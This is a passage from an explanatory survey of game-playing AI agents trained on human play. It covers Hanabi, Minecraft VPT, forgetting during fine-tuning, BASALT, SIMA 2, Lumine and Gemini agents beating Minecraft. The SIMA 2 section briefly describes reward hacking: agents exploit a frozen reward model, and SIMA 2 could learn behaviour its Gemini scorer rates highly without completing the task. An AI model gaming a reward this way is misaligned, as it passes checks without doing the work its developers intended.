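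Agents' better results with people in Overcooked are real, but they may have little to do with learning human conventions. Gessler and colleagues therefore designed new kitchens in which players sometimes have to establish a way of communicating during the game. Experience of more situations wasn't enough in these kitchens.

Hanabi depends more on conventions, because players must agree on what their hints mean. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two agents trained with human data, one with the same kind of penalty as Diplodocus. When paired with strangers of varying ability, both scored higher than human experts who had played for more than 500 hours. The experts did better when paired with other experts, although each group played only a few games.

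Researchers still don't know how much human data such agents need. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released only 3,079 human games of Hanabi, to encourage methods that learn from limited data. They test the agents with imitators trained on a much larger collection, which they keep on their own system so that developers can't train agents with those imitators.

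## Reinforcement learning after imitation of recorded play: Minecraft and open-world games

Researchers who train agents on human games of Hanabi or Overcooked have little data. Minecraft players have put hundreds of thousands of hours of play online, but mostly as video that doesn't record which keys they pressed. An agent needs that information to imitate them.

Minecraft puts players in a randomly generated world of blocks. They gather materials, craft tools from them, and use the tools to reach better materials.

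### Turning video into demonstrations

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained two networks. One, the labeller, infers the player's action at each moment in videos that lack a record of key presses, and the other imitates the players. They first paid contractors to play Minecraft normally while a program recorded the screen, keys and mouse, then trained the labeller on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

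Labelling is easier than playing because the labeller uses later frames as well as earlier ones. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have just pressed the key that opens it. A policy must choose the key before the inventory appears, so it has to infer what the player was trying to do. On recordings it hadn't trained on, the labeller identified 90.6 percent of key presses correctly and explained 97 percent of the variation in mouse movement.

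The researchers then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online. They used a classifier to remove stretches that showed the player's face, a channel logo or a different game mode, which left about 70,000 hours, or eight years of continuous play. The labeller added the actions, and the researchers trained a network with half a billion parameters to predict them, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

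The method needed much less paid play than the researchers had collected. They trained labellers on different amounts of it and then trained an imitator on each labeller's output. The imitators crafted more as the labellers' data grew to 100 hours, but improved little beyond that. Those 100 hours cost about $2,000. At that rate, 70,000 hours of contractors' play would have cost $1.4 million.

The imitator itself needed far more data. Imitators began to make crafting tables, which players need to make most other tools, only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of play. After further training on recordings of house building, only the imitator trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. That imitator's network was also about seven times as large as the others, so the extra video may not fully explain the difference.

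### How far imitation went by itself

The imitator learned to chop down trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under its feet. But it was slow, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. A proficient player can make their first in about 50 seconds.

Baker and colleagues trained the agent further to imitate narrower sets of recordings. After training on videos of the first few minutes of a new game, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but showed no new skills. Training on recordings of contractors building a simple house taught it to make wooden and stone tools.

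The imitator's play stopped improving a third of the way through its training on the videos. But the longer it trained on them, the better it did after the extra training on house building, so its earlier play was a poor measure of how much it had learned.

### Practising for a diamond pickaxe

During reinforcement learning, the agent had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe. It had to collect logs, make planks, sticks and a crafting table, make wooden and then stone tools, smelt iron in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and dig for diamonds. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes.

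The agent earned a reward for each item along the way, with larger rewards for later items. As with OpenAI Five, people decided which kinds of progress to reward. The agent also received the same kind of penalty as AlphaStar for departing from the imitation policy. It played about 1.3 million rounds, or more than 20 years of game time.

The table shows how far agents got from different starting points.

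| Starting policy | Penalty for leaving it | Progress after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | A few sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Imitation of all the videos | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces |
| The same, then imitation of early-game videos | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of rounds |
| The same, then imitation of early-game videos | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

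The agent trained without imitation failed at the first step, collecting a log. This takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the player is already facing a tree. An agent that attacks at random half the time has about one chance in a billion billion of doing this. Part of the difficulty came from using the same mouse and keyboard controls as people, at 20 actions a second. Earlier agents with simplified controls had obtained diamonds in about 0.1 percent of 15-minute rounds.

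Training on early-game videos before reinforcement learning also made a large difference. An agent that skipped this step never learned to smelt iron, although the general videos it had imitated showed players doing so. Baker and colleagues think the agent was so unlikely to try smelting, even when it had the materials, that it had no successes to learn from.

The best agent did better than people at some stages of the task and worse at the last one.

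| Item obtained within ten minutes | Best agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

People who found a diamond usually went on to make the pickaxe, while the agent did so about one time in eight. The agent had also practised this exact task for decades of game time, so the table doesn't show that it was as good as people at Minecraft in general.

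### How an agent forgets skills it has not used yet

The agent without the penalty started with the same imitated skills as the best agent but stopped making progress after about 100,000 rounds. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen.

Suppose an agent has learned from recordings both to chop wood and to smelt iron. Its first rounds end before it has any iron, so it practises only with wood. The updates that improve its chopping also change weights it needs for smelting. Because it gets no smelting practice to correct this, it has forgotten how to smelt iron by the time it has some.

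The blocked Pong agents forgot about the forbidden zone because they had stopped entering it. During reinforcement learning after imitation, the agent forgets skills it learned from recordings before it reaches the situations that need them, so it loses the benefit of those recordings.

This can happen when the agent knows the later part of a task but not the beginning, because it has to practise the beginning first. It can also happen when the agent has learned the whole task but still makes occasional mistakes. Suppose an imitator makes the right choice 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ends the round. It will get through 500 choices in about one round in 150, and the other rounds will give it no practice at anything after that point.

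Wołczyk and colleagues tested both cases in games. For the imperfect imitator, they used NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game with different levels each time. Their starting policy had learned from 115 billion moves by AutoAscend, a program that plays by hand-written rules. The policy scored more than 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend went much deeper.

In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent trained only on the rooms from Room 7 onwards, then played from the beginning. As it learned the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to recover when the agent reached Room 7 again, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level.

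### Which remedies worked

The researchers tried several ways to preserve the earlier skills during reinforcement learning. Kickstarting, much like the penalty in the Minecraft study, penalises the agent for departing from its starting policy in the situations it currently meets. Rehearsal applies a similar penalty in situations stored from the earlier training, so the agent keeps practising the right response to Room 7 while it is still learning Room 1.

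Elastic weight consolidation protects the network's weights instead of its behaviour. It adds the penalty

Σ F (θ* − θ)²

where θ* is a weight before reinforcement learning, θ is its current value, and F measures how much the old skills depend on that weight. Moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.5 if F is 50, but only 0.01 if F is 1. The agent can therefore change unimportant weights freely.

| Remedy | NetHack | Montezuma's Revenge |
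|---|---|---|
| None | Got worse and did not recover | Worse than with rehearsal |
| Kickstarting | Best, with over 10,000 points | Failed |
| Rehearsal | Second best, well above the starting policy | Best |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Poor, and declined during training | Learned quickly but levelled off early |

Kickstarting failed in Montezuma's Revenge because the starting policy had never seen the early rooms, so the penalty for departing from that policy pushed the agent to copy useless behaviour there. In NetHack, the starting policy already played the first level fairly well, so staying close to it helped.

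Even in NetHack, kickstarting did not preserve one skill well, which was solving puzzle levels where the player has to push boxes onto targets. Solving these levels earns no immediate reward but gives access to valuable equipment. The agent didn't reach them early in training, so kickstarting couldn't apply its penalty there. Rehearsal preserved the skill better because its stored situations included these puzzles.

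By the same reasoning, rehearsal might have helped the Minecraft agent that never learned to smelt iron, but Baker and colleagues tested only the penalty. A Minecraft training run with stored situations from later in the game would be a useful comparison.

A fourth remedy is to keep old examples in the replay memory, as Hester and colleagues did with human play in Atari games. This worked in a simulated robot task with four stages, although rehearsal worked better, completing all four stages 80 percent of the time. Without a remedy, an agent that could already complete the last two stages learned no faster than one starting from scratch.

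None of the starting policies in these tests learned from people. The results are good evidence about forgetting, but they don't show how well the remedies preserve the more varied habits in human recordings. Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that preserving a poor starting policy can stop an agent from improving, as the demonstrations did in Enduro. They found forgetting in networks of every size they tried, but tested none with more than a billion parameters.

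### BASALT: tasks without a score

The diamond pickaxe suited reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the player has each item needed to make it. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a house looks good. The BASALT contests used Minecraft tasks whose success is similarly hard to check, such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it.

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes a contest whose tasks deliberately had no reward functions. An earlier contest, MineRL Diamond, had given entrants a reward function and a fixed set of human demonstrations. BASALT entrants could use any kind of feedback that a contractor who knew Minecraft could give after less than 30 minutes of extra instruction. The aim was to solve the tasks with as little human feedback as possible.

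People then judged the finished agents. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the organisers of the 2022 contest turned these judgements into a ranking with TrueSkill, which estimates each entrant's skill from the results of comparisons. Human judgement could therefore affect both an agent's training and its ranking.

The rankings don't show whether human feedback works better than imitation or hand-written rules, because entrants could combine them. The 2021 winners, a team that included Vinicius Goecks, used all three. They trained a navigation policy on recorded play and an image classifier on people's labels, and wrote rules that decided which part of the task to do next. Their win is evidence for the combination, but measuring what each part added would require removing one part at a time and having the same judges score the results.

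### When a model sets the tasks and scores the play

Human judges are too slow to score millions of rounds of practice. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind describes an agent that practises tasks that Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, sets and scores. SIMA 2 sees the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in many 3D games.

The agent starts as a version of Gemini and learns to play mostly from human recordings, which pair the screen and the player's actions with a written instruction. The training data also includes some of Gemini's original non-gaming data. The developers found this mixture crucial for preserving existing abilities such as reasoning and conversation. It resembles rehearsal, in which a network keeps training on old material while it learns something new.

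In a new environment, one Gemini model then proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the attempts to provide rewards. SIMA 2 learned basic control of games from human play, but it has acquired new skills by learning from its own scored attempts.

Replacing people with a model removes the wait for human feedback, but agents can still learn to hack the reward. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, agents found situations that a frozen reward model scored far too highly. SIMA 2 could similarly learn behaviour that Gemini scores highly but that doesn't complete the task.

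SIMA 2 does much better than its predecessor, SIMA 1, on a new and harder set of tests that includes two games neither agent had trained on, ASKA and a research version of Minecraft (Google DeepMind, 2025). But SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, a much more capable model than the one behind SIMA 1, and was trained on an additional game, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from human play and how much from Gemini's knowledge.

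### Lumine: hours of play from imitation

SIMA 2 practises after imitation, but another agent from 2025 completed long missions without that step. ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Lumine*, the work of a research group at TikTok's parent company, describes an agent for Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game. Its training had three stages:

- 1,731 hours of human play, to learn the controls and basic skills
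- 200 hours of play paired with instructions
- 15 hours of examples that taught it when and how to reason before acting.

None of these stages involved reinforcement learning. During the first stage, the agent learned to interact with objects, then to fight and use menus, and finally to navigate and use the game's special mechanics. After the second stage, it succeeded in more than 80 percent of short tasks lasting from ten seconds to several minutes.

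After all three stages, Lumine completed a main storyline that takes people about five hours. It finished the first act about as efficiently as expert players. The reasoning examples came only from that act, so its success in the other two acts suggests that it could apply the same kind of reasoning to new missions, although the 1,731 hours of human play had included those acts. In a stronger test, it completed a one-hour mission in a new region of the game that was absent from all the training data. It also completed the five-hour first chapter of another game, Honkai: Star Rail, without further training.

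This looks like a large advance on the Minecraft imitator, which seldom made a crafting table in an hour. Two other differences probably helped. Lumine began with a model that already understood images and text, and Genshin Impact guides players through missions of increasing difficulty, while Minecraft doesn't tell players what to make next. Lumine completed hours of a guided game without reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have made it better.

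Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) test recorded play more directly in *NitroGen*. Like Baker and colleagues, they extracted players' actions from online videos automatically, but they used 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. On games outside this collection, the resulting agent succeeded at up to 52 percent more tasks, in relative terms, than agents trained from scratch. This comparison isolates the benefit of imitating play from other games better than a comparison between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 does.

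### Lumine 2 finishes Cyberpunk 2077

In December 2026, Lumine 2 became the first agent to complete the main storylines of big-budget modern games. It had trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that the agent finished Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. The average player takes about 27.3 hours to finish Cyberpunk 2077, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

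Lumine 2 also finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that wasn't in its training data. The story and locations were new to the agent, but an expansion shares most of its controls and menus with the original game. Unfamiliar games are a harder test. Faisal counts 14 of them among the 35 games in the evaluation, and the agent made hours of progress in each.

The agent keeps the last 24 seconds of play in memory, along with a record of the last several minutes. Its main weaknesses are now remembering what has happened and learning from it during a game, rather than pressing the right keys, which is where the Minecraft agent that started from scratch got stuck.

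It is hard to tell from the finishing times which change made Lumine 2 so much more capable than Lumine. Lumine 2 had about six times as much recorded play, from many games instead of one, but it also had a longer memory and a newer underlying model. The finishing times also don't show how reliable the agent is, and Faisal notes that the published results give no success rates or retry counts for individual games.

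Other researchers can investigate this because the developers released the model and 8,788 hours of the gameplay data. Training the same model on a tenth of the recordings, or on recordings from fewer games, would show how much the size and variety of the data matter. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards, with and without rehearsal, would show whether it still improves the agent and whether the agent still forgets.

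### Beating Minecraft by writing programs

General-purpose models have also played Minecraft without imitating anyone's key presses. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents whose only instruction was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, shared what they learned and divided the work among themselves. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times.

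The researchers could pause or stop the run at any time but never needed to intervene. They didn't assign roles or write a plan. Human knowledge still helped, since Gemini had learned from human-written text and the agents used Mineflayer, a ready-made library for controlling Minecraft characters.

That library makes the result hard to compare with Baker and colleagues' agent, which had to move the mouse and hold down the attack key for every log. The Gemini agents had stone tools after six minutes and iron tools after 14. They reached the dragon's world in about half the total time, then spent 13 hours destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon. This was a single run on the Easy setting, so it doesn't show how often such a team would succeed.
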